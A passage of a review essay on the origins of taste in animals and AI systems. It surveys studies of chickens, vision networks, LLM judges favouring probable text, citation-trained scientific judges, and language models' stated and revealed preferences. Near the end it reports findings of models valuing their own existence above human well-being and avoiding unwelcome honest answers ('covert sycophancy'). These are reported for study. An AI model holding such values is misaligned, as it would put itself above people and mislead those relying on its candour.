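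*Preference for symmetry is experience dependent in newborn chicks (Gallus gallus)* (2007) provides further evidence that experience matters. Chicks one or two days old pecked more at asymmetrical patterns, and preferred symmetrical ones only after a period of normal rearing. Chicks that had gone without food or been fed by hand showed no preference, so learning to peck at food may produce the preference for symmetry.

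In *Chickens prefer beautiful humans* (2002), experimenters trained chickens to react to an average woman's face but not to an average man's, or the reverse. When tested on other faces, the chickens showed preferences consistent with the sexual preferences of university students. The experimenters concluded that human preferences arise from general properties of nervous systems and not from adaptations specific to faces.

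*Peak shift* can explain the chickens' behaviour. A system that learns to tell two categories apart often responds most strongly to examples that exaggerate the difference, so a chicken trained to peck at women's faces might peck most at a face that is more feminine than average. But the students' preference for the same faces could have a different cause.

The birds acted on their preferences by choosing where to peck or feed, but food had given them a reason to choose. The starlings had learned that certain patterns meant good food, so they may have been looking for the pattern most likely to mean a meal. Training a bird to recognise patterns without a reward would be a purer test of the by-product view, but it is hard to get a bird to show what it has recognised without rewarding it.

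### Ease of processing

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a mind takes in what it perceives, and fluency theories hold that people like what is easy to process. Dibot, Tieo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* that the brain processes symmetrical, fractal and natural-looking images efficiently and that people generally find them attractive. Fluency therefore gives the by-product view one explanation for all these preferences instead of a separate one for each.

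Dibot and colleagues measured efficiency by *sparsity*, which is high when a few units do most of the work. One simple measure of sparsity is

sparsity = 1 − (average activity)² / (average of the squared activities)

Sparsity is 0 if four units each have an activity of 1, but 0.75 if one has an activity of 4 and the others have none, even though the total is the same. In a convolutional network that processed faces, figurative paintings and abstract paintings, sparsity explained up to 28% of the variation in people's beauty ratings (a correlation of about 0.53). Adding a measure based on the images' features raised this to as much as 47%.

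However, sparsity was associated with higher ratings in some layers and lower ratings in others. Ease of processing therefore can't be measured in a network as a single quantity, and researchers need human ratings to find out which layers' sparsity predicts higher ratings and which layers' predicts lower ones.

Fluency could also mean typicality, or how closely an image matches the network's usual representation of its category. This is similar to Johnstone's explanation, and to Schmidhuber's idea that a face close to the typical one needs few bits to store. *Comparing activation typicality and sparsity in a deep CNN* found that sparsity predicted the attractiveness of faces more robustly than typicality. Measuring typicality against the average for a single gender or ethnic group didn't improve its predictions. The two measures predicted attractiveness best in different layers, so they may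 capture different aspects of fluency.

More recent work puts the idea in terms of energy. PsyPost's *New neuroscience research reveals surprising biological link between beauty and brain energy* describes a test of whether people prefer images that take less energy to see. The researchers gave nearly 5,000 pictures to VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to categorise objects and scenes, and calculated a "metabolic cost" for each from the network's activity. They report a link between this measure and how much people liked the pictures. *Integrative processing in deep neural networks and human visual cortex* examined one way a visual system could save effort, by combining the parts of a scene into a more efficient representation of the whole. The researchers compared a network's activity for a whole picture with its average activity for the two halves, and found that this measure of integration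 predicts the beauty of natural scenes.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks*, tried to make images more beautiful without using any human ratings. They proposed that a beautiful image strengthens the combinations of pixels that matter to a classifier and weakens the rest. For two regions A and B, the strength of a combination is

I = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

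where f is the network's output when it can see only those regions. Suppose a dog's eye alone gives an output of 0.1, its nose alone gives 0.2, both together give 0.8, and neither gives 0. The combination is then worth 0.5. Cheng and colleagues adjusted the hue, saturation, brightness and sharpness of pictures to make the strong combinations stronger and the weak ones weaker. They report that the results were more beautiful "to some extent". This is a useful kind of test, since the network's own activity determined how to change the pictures. But Cheng and colleagues chose which property of the activity to increase, and the network itself had no tendency to seek such pictures.

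The same is true of sparsity and metabolic energy use. A brain may have some mechanism that turns easy processing into pleasure, but a classifier like VGG-19 has nothing that responds to how demanding its own processing is, so it categorises demanding and easy pictures in the same way.

Fluency also can't be the whole explanation of taste, because a blank wall is very easy to process and few people find it beautiful.

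### Ease now and learning for later

Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, deal with the blank wall by adding a second source of value. In their model, an observer's perceptual system is tuned to certain kinds of input, and each new experience changes the tuning slightly. The value of an experience is

value = a × (ease of processing it now) + b × (improvement in processing what the observer expects to meet later)

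How easily an observer processes an input depends on how probable the input is given the observer's current tuning. The second term, learning, is positive if the experience brings that tuning closer to the inputs the observer expects in future. For example, a blank wall is easy to process, but the observer learns nothing from looking at it.

Suppose a listener's hearing is tuned to songs around 0 on some musical scale, but she expects to hear songs around 2 from now on. Both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Each song moves her tuning halfway towards itself, a is 1 and b is 2. These invented numbers give the following values, with ease measured relative to a song at 0:

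| Song | Ease now | Improvement for later | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.125 | −2.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −8.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

The listener prefers a song that is slightly unfamiliar. The songs at −1 and 1 are equally hard to process, but she dislikes the one at −1 because it moves her tuning away from the music she expects to hear. In this model, learning is valuable only if it prepares the observer for what is coming, whereas in Schmidhuber's theory any progress in compression is rewarding.

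The model also covers repetition. If she hears the song at 1 three times, its value falls from 1.25 to 0.56 and then to 0.27, because each hearing leaves less to learn. If b were 0, the value would rise from −0.5 to −0.13 and then to −0.03, as the song became easier to process. People do tire of some things and grow fond of others, and the model has the advantage of producing both patterns. But this flexibility also makes it hard to refute unless researchers estimate a, b and the observer's expectations separately from the ratings they want to explain.

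This account treats taste as only partly a by-product of perception. The first term requires only a perceptual system that processes some inputs more easily than others. The second requires the observer to value being better prepared, which is closer to the drives that designers build into curious machines.

### Reading beauty ratings out of vision networks

Researchers have also asked how much of human taste they can predict from a network that has never seen a rating. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, used 900 photographs, each rated for beauty by at least 100 people. They fed the photographs to trained networks, recorded the activity in each layer, and fitted a linear decoder that predicted the average rating from that activity. They then tested the decoder on photographs it hadn't used. Their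 measure is

share explained = (correlation of predicted with actual ratings)² / (reliability of the ratings)²

The reliability was 0.988, so there was almost no noise in the averages. The decoder explained these shares, using the best layer in each network:

| What the decoder used | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on images alone, average of 18 | 61% |
| The best of those 18 | 75% |
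| OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on images and captions | 80.5% to 87% |
| A language model's activity for machine-written captions, best combination | 60% |
| The same with GPT-2 and a simpler captioning system | 39% |
| Counts of the words in those simpler captions | 19% |

The 61% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. Language seems to add fairly little. CLIP had far more training data than most other models, so Conwell and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture, trained on the same 15 million images. Adding captions to image training raised the explained share by about 7 percentage points, but training only to match images with captions was no better than training on images alone.

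These networks therefore contain most of the information needed to predict average beauty ratings, without any training on beauty. Conwell and colleagues argue that if human brains represent images in a similar way, they might need only a simple further step to judge beauty.

But the decoder learned from human ratings which directions in the network's activity to count as beautiful. If the ratings were reversed, so that the ugliest photograph got the highest score, a new decoder would work exactly as well with the signs of all its weights reversed, although the network hadn't changed. The result therefore can't show that the network is biased towards beauty, because it would be equally good evidence of a bias towards ugliness.

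The decoder may also rely on what the photographs show. A network that can tell a beach from a rubbish heap has information that helps predict the ratings, whether or not it represents anything like beauty. Because the ratings are averages, the decoder predicts what people agree on, which leaves out much of what we usually mean by taste.

Some researchers have looked for sensitivity to beauty in untrained networks. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty*, if a network with random connections can detect beauty, the ability would seem to be a by-product of basic processing rather than experience. That would resemble the architectural explanation of simplicity bias. However, a random network preserves much of the information in a picture, and detecting beauty in this sense doesn't involve preferring it.

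The same objection applies when a network produces images. Janik (2021), *Aesthetics and neural network image representations*, started with a network trained to generate realistic photographs, with no human art in its training data. Janik multiplied each of its roughly 55 million weights by a random number, usually between about 0.65 and 1.35. Many of the altered networks produced pictures that looked like paintings or sketches, often with a consistent style across different subjects. The method worked well for buildings, landscapes and some objects, but not for all subjects. Janik thinks the results show that aesthetic properties can emerge from a network's way of representing the visual world. However, random changes to the weights produced these pictures and people found them attractive, without the network choosing them over realistic ones.

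### Whether models agree about beautiful images

Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, compared vision models without fitting a decoder. He measured the overlap between their nearest neighbours, which shows how far the models represent the same pictures as similar. Researchers use the same measure to study whether representations converge. The overlap between DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, and several other models was greater for photographs that people had rated as beautiful than for those with low or middling ratings. Rusnak concludes that beauty has an objective basis, although he thinks human culture also shapes it.

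Rusnak tested two alternative explanations. The first was that the models were more familiar with beautiful images, but he found that the beautiful photographs were further from ImageNet than the others. The second was that the beautiful photographs covered fewer subjects, since he found that models agree more when a set contains fewer kinds of object. To test this, he added a collection of mostly Asian art rated by Chinese people and kept only one picture for each kind of object that a classifier detected, and the difference remained.

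The control for familiarity is weaker than it looks because ImageNet is only part of DINOv2's training data. An image could be unusual for ImageNet and still resemble other pictures in that data. Rusnak argues that people tend to upload and share pictures that look good. If so, models trained on pictures from the internet will have trained on many beautiful ones, and the data-based view could explain their agreement. This explanation doesn't cover one of the models he tested, which had trained only on ImageNet. Low-rated photographs may also be more often blurred or badly lit, which could make them harder for any model to represent consistently.

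*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) found a similar pattern with artificial images. The study used 1,000 cases in which a person had written a description, received two generated pictures and chosen one. In every pair of vision and language models tested, the representations of the chosen pictures matched those of the descriptions more closely. The researchers attribute this to meaning, since people tend to choose the picture that better fits their description and the models represent that fit. Agreement between models can therefore track human preferences for reasons unrelated to beauty.

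Rusnak's method has the advantage that nobody specifies which direction is beautiful. But agreement between models doesn't show that they prefer anything, because two models could represent a set of pictures in exactly the same way without either favouring those pictures over others.

### Model judges and probable text

Researchers can get a preference from a language model without a decoder by asking it to score or compare pieces of text, and they often use models as judges in this way. A language model also assigns every text a probability, which is a natural measure of how easily the model can process it. Researchers usually report this as *perplexity*, which is low when the model gives the words in a text high probabilities. For example, if the model gives each word a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

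Fluency theory would predict that model judges favour text with low perplexity. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found this preference when they used language models to rate summaries.

A model's preference for probable text could be reasonable, since garbled sentences are both improbable and bad. To account for this, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges' scores with people's. Models scored low-perplexity (more probable) text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. The researchers suggest that models tend to favour their own writing because it usually has low perplexity.

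Pretraining teaches a language model only to predict text, yet the probabilities it learns seem to influence how it judges text. This is closer to the by-product view than the results from vision networks are. The probabilities also resemble the first term in Brielmann and Dayan's model, where ease of processing depends on how probable the observer finds an input.

But the evidence is a correlation, and low perplexity might go with another property that models overvalue, such as a conventional style. The judges had also been post-trained, which could have taught them to reward that style directly. Researchers could test for this by taking texts that differ in probability but that people consider equally good, and comparing the same model's scores for them before and after post-training. Even then, a judge gives its score in response to a question about quality, so the score doesn't establish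 that the model would choose the more probable text if it could decide what to read.

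## The view that taste must be learned from people

The decoders that predicted beauty ratings from vision networks had to learn from people which pictures counted as beautiful. Perhaps systems can acquire any such taste only from people's verdicts or writing, because what people find beautiful, interesting or worth doing depends on their culture and purposes. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of a popular program for scoring images, argues that what people call "aesthetic" can't be separated from personal taste and cultural values. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trace a similar idea to Hume, who thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

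It is fairly easy to show that a system can learn taste from people, but much harder to show that it can't get taste any other way. The second claim gains support if a system trained on one group's judgments does badly on another group's, because then perception alone can't determine what is good.

Researchers usually collect these verdicts as choices between two items. A network gives each item a score s, and the *Bradley–Terry* model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

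P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The network can then serve as a *reward model*, whose scores help train another model.

### Citations as a signal of scientific taste

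Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to recognise and propose research with long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair were matched by field and date, and one had significantly more citations. A language model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and received a reward if it picked the paper with more citations.

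The researchers tested every pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for a model with 30 billion weights:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
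| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. The smallest model improved far more, from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its starting score was so far below chance that it had probably been choosing the same position whatever the papers were. Much of its improvement may have come from no longer doing this.

It is less clear how well the judgement carries over to other fields. Training the 30-billion-weight model only on computer science raised its accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training it on all fields raised it to 81.2%. But a different model, with 32 billion weights, did about as well overall when trained on computer science alone as when trained on all fields.

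Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. After training, a panel of three language models preferred the larger generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When an untrained language model acted as the judge during training, the generator still won 73.0% of the time, 23 points above an even split. Learning from citations added another 8.5 points. For papers published after the training period, it added 12.5 points, raising the win rate from 70.5% to 83.0%. No person judged the ideas or carried them out.

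Citations are also a doubtful measure of taste. The judge had to pick the paper with more citations, and someone can predict which song will top the charts without liking it. Fashionable topics and useful tools also attract citations, while important papers can take years to get them. The judge did learn more than which groups and subjects are popular, since Tong and colleagues found that it still improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about similar topics. Its success at predicting reviewers' scores is better evidence of taste, because reviewers are supposed to assess quality. It also predicted online attention successfully, but it may have done so just by learning what gets noticed.

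### Proposals compared with what researchers did next

A researcher with good taste also has to come up with something worth doing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They gave the models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, asked for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers published in 2026.

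To compare citations, Zhong and colleagues divided the number of sources two documents share by the total number of different sources they cite. Two documents with 30 sources each and 10 in common score 10/50, or 0.2. To compare ideas, they used a language model to match summaries of the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, with more weight on parts that rarely match. Because researchers don't all have the same ideas either, they measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another and called this the human level. The models reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. Some sets of proposals remained far below the human level even when they were up to 17 times larger.

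The models were better at finding problems than at finding ways to solve them. In one area, when the researchers assigned topics to Llama 4 Scout, its proposals matched the problems of 10% of the human papers but the approaches of less than 1%. Some of this drop is normal, since the human papers matched each other's problems 28% of the time and approaches 4% of the time. For example, one human paper dealt with the delay in loading parts of a large model by retraining the component that chooses which parts to use. A proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need.

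A proposal without a human counterpart could be a good idea that researchers have overlooked. Eleven reviewers therefore rated 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave the papers 70.7 for expected success and the proposals 50.4. Proposals without a human counterpart got 46.6. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models lack taste rather than merely having different preferences.

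That conclusion seems too strong. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, so matching more human ideas doesn't always mean higher quality. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, which may have affected their ratings. The six models included small ones from Anthropic and Google, but no flagship from either company or from OpenAI.

The two studies are compatible, since choosing the better of two finished papers is easier than finding a good approach. But Zhong and colleagues also cite research in which model judges disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound. This is a reason to be cautious about Scientific Thinker, which relied on such judges for both training and evaluation.

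### What makes mathematics interesting

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100, and gave the same task to 12 language models. Each model's average ratings explained 48% to 78% of the variation in people's averages. The averages from a random half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as another group of people did. The study used only 18 problems, though, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", which may have made agreement easier.

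The models were worse at reproducing the range of opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match the people's. The distance was 12.4 points for the best model and over 15 for the rest, compared with 9.5 between two halves of the human group. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the distance to 9.1. Average ratings can therefore resemble people's even when a single model's ratings don't represent the variety of human tastes.

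The models may also have rated problems for different reasons than people did. Difficulty ratings explained at least 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for people. On problems written by language models, the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which wasn't statistically significant. A model that equates difficulty with interest can agree with people on ordinary competition problems but disagree with them on unfamiliar ones.

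In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) started from the theorems that mathematicians single out. The main source was Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, whose contributors mark some theorems as main results, list some as important, and name some. Gangloff described each theorem by measurable features, such as proof length, and fitted a weight to each feature to predict which theorems people had singled out.

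The weights gave higher scores to new results whose proofs are long compared with their statements and draw on a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields. Given a marked theorem and an unmarked one from the same subfield, the formula ranked the marked one higher 78.3% of the time. A language model given the full proofs did better on the curated lists and about equally well elsewhere. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem didn't improve the predictions.

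Gangloff also measured how much of this taste is common to the three ways of singling out theorems:

share kept = (accuracy with common weights − 0.5) / (accuracy with own weights − 0.5)

For main results this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for the lists and 98% for named theorems. Giving each subfield its own weights didn't help, although individual authors had small, stable tastes of their own.

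This suggests a compromise between learning taste from people and finding it in the material. A computer can measure the features by itself and needs people's choices only to set a few weights. One feature, the length of the proof relative to the statement, resembles compression progress because a short statement replaces a long argument. But on its own, this feature ranked marked theorems higher only 68.5% of the time.

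The formula's common weights transferred well to a list of 100 famous theorems in another library, but they ranked that library's named elementary laws, such as the commutative law, below ordinary results. The features also couldn't reliably distinguish a real theorem from dull variants of it. Mathematicians learn from one another what to value, so their agreement doesn't prove that a learner without their training would come to value the same theorems.

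### Borrowing a sense of interest from a language model

An agent that seeks learning progress may get better at tasks nobody cares about. *OMNI* (2023) deals with this by using a language model to choose tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. Its premise is that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned something about what people find interesting, so researchers don't need to define "interesting" themselves.

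In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also invents new tasks and writes code for the environments in which an agent attempts them. The system compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive, and a language model decides whether it is interesting, for instance because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. The archive matters because a task that was interesting at first may be tedious after many variations.

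Gangloff objects that such agents take their standard from a model without checking it against what people select. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest one way this could go wrong, since a model that equates interest with difficulty might keep choosing harder tasks.

### Ratings that don't transfer

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores images for beauty, and developers widely use it to select training pictures for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, it was trained mainly on ratings from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Their taste can therefore influence what an image generator learns to draw.

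Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether such scores apply to graphic design. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. They used nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. The table shows how often each system agreed with the majority of a group:

| System | Agreement with designers |
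|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| LAION-Aesthetic-V2 | 49.9% |
| Six vision-language models | 50.9% to 53.9% |
| HPSv2.1, trained on over 640,000 human comparisons | 54.3% |
| Small network trained on the designers' own choices | 61.1% |

The result is slightly unfair to the LAION scorer, because four of the criteria concern whether the design follows the client's instructions, which the scorer never sees. On the other five criteria, it averaged about 53.5%, which is still poor.

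Zhu and colleagues report that a single designer agrees with the majority 74.1% of the time, but that majority includes the designer's own vote. Five people choosing at random would score about 69% by the same method. If we instead compare each designer with the other four and count ties as half, the reported votes give about 60%. So designers often disagree, and no system could match the majority very closely. Even so, the small network was right on only 65.3% of the pairs on which all five designers agreed, so it missed much of what they agree on.

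These results support the view that taste depends on who is judging and what the picture is for. Hundreds of thousands of judgments of generated images, mostly in the style of photographs, were less useful here than a much smaller number from designers. But the experiment changed both the judges and the kind of picture, so it can't separate the two effects.

*AesCanvas* (2026) provides more direct evidence about purpose, since it tests whether models can tell if an image suits a particular context. Models built to assess beauty scored below 30%, while the best general-purpose model reached 91.69%. On the yes-or-no questions, the specialised models accepted 59% to 77% of the images, although only 38% were suitable. A general-purpose model has probably learned from a lot of text what pictures are for, which beauty ratings alone don't teach.

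Current general models have trouble explaining their judgements. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), leading models agreed moderately with professional designers about how good an app or website looked. But when the experimenters deliberately spoiled a design, the best model fully identified what was wrong and where in only 24.7% of cases.

### Whether models agree about music and images

If different models get their taste from similar human sources, they should often agree. Wang, Pan and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026) with 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop groups. Six audio model versions ranked each group's songs, and 28 vision model versions ranked its videos with the sound removed. The models compared every pair in both orders, five times each.

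Wang and colleagues report agreement as Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. W tends to be higher when there are fewer judges, so it is easier to compare songs with videos after converting it to the average correlation between two judges:

average correlation = (number of judges × W − 1) / (number of judges − 1)

The models agreed fairly well about videos and much less about songs. For videos, W ranged from 0.470 to 0.769 across the groups (average correlations of about 0.45 to 0.76). For songs, it ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 (average correlations of about −0.04 to 0.31). The rankings of songs and of their videos were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06.

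Model families from different developers agreed about the videos, but this may not reveal an independent taste. Every model was instructed to act as an experienced critic and to consider choreography, camera work, styling, editing and production value, so models that can all recognise an expensive production would agree even without a preference of their own. Many of the 28 versions were also closely related, and some were the same model with its written reasoning turned on or off.

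Wang and colleagues collected no human judgements of quality, but they compared the video rankings with early YouTube views for three of the groups. They found correlations of 0.36 to 0.66, and only the highest remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Who specified these tastes

People specified most of these tastes, though not always by writing down what was good:

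| System | Source of its standard |
|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | Citation counts |
| Scientific Thinker | The verdicts of Scientific Judge |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Ratings, mainly from photographers and AI enthusiasts |
| Small design network | Choices by ten designers |
| Theorem formula | Mathematicians' selections, applied to features Gangloff chose |
| OMNI | A language model's training, which researchers chose to rely on |
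| K-pop judges | Criteria in the instructions, applied in ways the models had learned |

The first five systems were trained to match human choices, directly or through another model, so their tastes aren't emergent preferences. The language models are harder to classify. Nobody seems to have told the reasoning models that difficult problems are interesting, and the K-pop instructions didn't specify how to weigh choreography against editing. Both preferences could have come from human writing, post-training, or the way the models process pictures and text.

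A preference learned from people's writing can still be emergent, since a model can pick up a taste from text without anyone making that taste a training objective. Researchers could test how much the writing matters by training otherwise identical models with and without reviews and criticism, then comparing how they rank the same videos.

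## Whether language models have stable preferences

A language model asked to choose between two options will nearly always pick one, but a single choice doesn't establish a preference. The model might have chosen the other option if we had listed it first or phrased the question differently. Researchers therefore collect thousands of choices from the same model and check how consistent the choices are with one another.

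### From choices to scores

The usual method is to fit the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use for human verdicts, to the language model's own choices. Researchers often report the scores in *Elo* points, a scale from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

If A leads B by 600 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1.5), or about 0.032, so the model should choose A about 97% of the time. A lead of 200 points gives 76%.

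An algorithm can fit scores to any set of choices, even random ones, so researchers also check for cycles. A model's choices form a cycle if it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three options agrees with all of those choices. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

The rate also depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose a model's choices follow the formula exactly, and it chooses once between each pair of three equally spaced options:

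| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the better neighbour | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 97% | 0.2% |
| 200 points | 76% | 10% |
| 50 points | 57% | 24% |
| 0 points | 50% | 25% |

At a gap of 50 points, the model has a fixed score for every option and still produces almost as many cycles as random choice. A high rate of cycles therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks consistent scores. A low rate on very different options is weak evidence of how the model would choose between similar ones.

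### Coherence in larger models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models have more coherent preferences. The researchers tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each question, the model read two descriptions and had to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

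They used a slightly different formula, which treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a single number:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average value is 1 higher than the other outcome's, the model should choose x 76% of the time when both have a σ of 1, but only 59% of the time when both have a σ of 3. A model can therefore have firm preferences about some outcomes and unsteady ones about others.

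Larger models were more decisive and produced fewer cycles, with cycles in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. The two findings overlap, since a model with consistent scores produces fewer cycles when its preferences are stronger. But decisiveness alone couldn't explain the result, because a model that made a firm but arbitrary choice for every pair would still produce cycles in 25% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of these values are disturbing. They report cases where a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

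These were mainly stated preferences. Nobody gave a model a parrot, and no model had to live with its answer.

### Choices that models have to carry out

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten developers act on their choices. Each model named the task it chose on the first line of its reply and then had to start on it.

In one experiment, language models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three of the tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. A model might prefer to write less whatever the task, so the experiment compared tedious and creative tasks at the same length of output. Models usually chose the shorter version more often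 when the task was tedious.

This gap was larger in models that scored higher on a composite index of capability tests. The correlation between the gap and capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering. Among nine that don't, it was 0.58, which wasn't statistically significant. The more capable reasoning models tended to choose less of the tedious work and more of the creative work.

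Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but it could also be caution. Each Roman numeral is either right or wrong, so a list of 160 gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a list of 80, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model that had learned to avoid errors might choose the shorter list even if it didn't dislike tedium. Researchers could test this with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word repeatedly.

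In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The questions fell into ten categories of 20 each. Nine categories used questions from the website Quora, and the tenth consisted of "leisure" questions, which the researchers derived from what models write when they can write anything. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept and requests for troubleshooting came next. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements. The gap between the best-liked and least-liked categories was typically over 600 points.

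The researchers also estimated the effect of individual features of a question, holding the others constant. Converted into probabilities, some of the average effects are:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of choosing it over an otherwise similar question |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that the answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
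| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the avoidance of unwelcome truths as covert sycophancy. In their view, training may have taught models to stop flattering people openly without removing the underlying tendency. This interpretation goes beyond what the experiment shows, because a model had to pass over one question whatever it did, and the person who had asked that question wasn't part of the conversation. The measurement is also somewhat uncertain, because each model labelled the questions itself and the models agreed only moderately on the labels. A model might tend to label as "unwelcome" the questions it avoids for some other reason.

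The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of realistic professional work. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical jobs over real estate, retail and finance. The researchers stopped each reply after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Different models had similar preferences, especially about questions. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of question categories had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for rankings of industries. When models had free time and access to a computer, their activities varied more. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

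### Leisure questions and probable text

The preference for leisure questions depends on how the researchers made those questions. They first asked models to write essays on any topic. The language model Llama 3.3 70B classified 84% of 400 resulting essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. The researchers also had Llama write casual questions that could have prompted such essays. For instance, an essay about fungi led to a question about what makes fungi so special.

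A leisure question therefore calls for the kind of text models are already most likely to produce. Model judges tend to give high scores to text they find probable, and a model might similarly choose the question whose answer it can produce most readily. If so, the experiment would have measured the same tendency twice, first in the essays and then in the choices.

The comparison may also reflect the questions' wording rather than their subject, because a language model wrote all 20 leisure questions and people wrote the other 180. Wang and colleagues found that models generally prefer well-written questions. They told Llama to imitate the messy style of real Quora users, which probably reduced the difference in wording but may not have removed it.

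A preference for probable text doesn't explain all of the study's results, though. A Roman numeral has only one correct form, so a capable model can give it a very high probability, but it could continue a metaphor in many ways. A model that preferred probable text should therefore tend to accept longer lists of numbers to convert. Instead, models chose the shorter list more often for tedious tasks like this one than for creative tasks.

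Researchers could test the explanation for leisure questions directly by measuring the probability each model assigns to a question and to its own answer, then checking whether leisure questions still have an advantage after controlling for those probabilities. They could also add human-written questions about memory and machine-written questions about broken printers. If probability explained the whole effect, the models would still have a stable tendency that apparently nobody intended, but "leisure" would be a misleading name for it.

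### Preferences of Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, also ranks tasks by Elo score. Inventing imaginary worlds and languages came near the top. Anthropic then varied the tasks to find out why the model preferred them. Inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems appealed to the model as much as inventing languages, but reducing the language task to a simple vocabulary list made it much less appealing. This is better evidence than the ranking alone because it suggests that the preference depends on complexity and novelty rather than on languages in particular.

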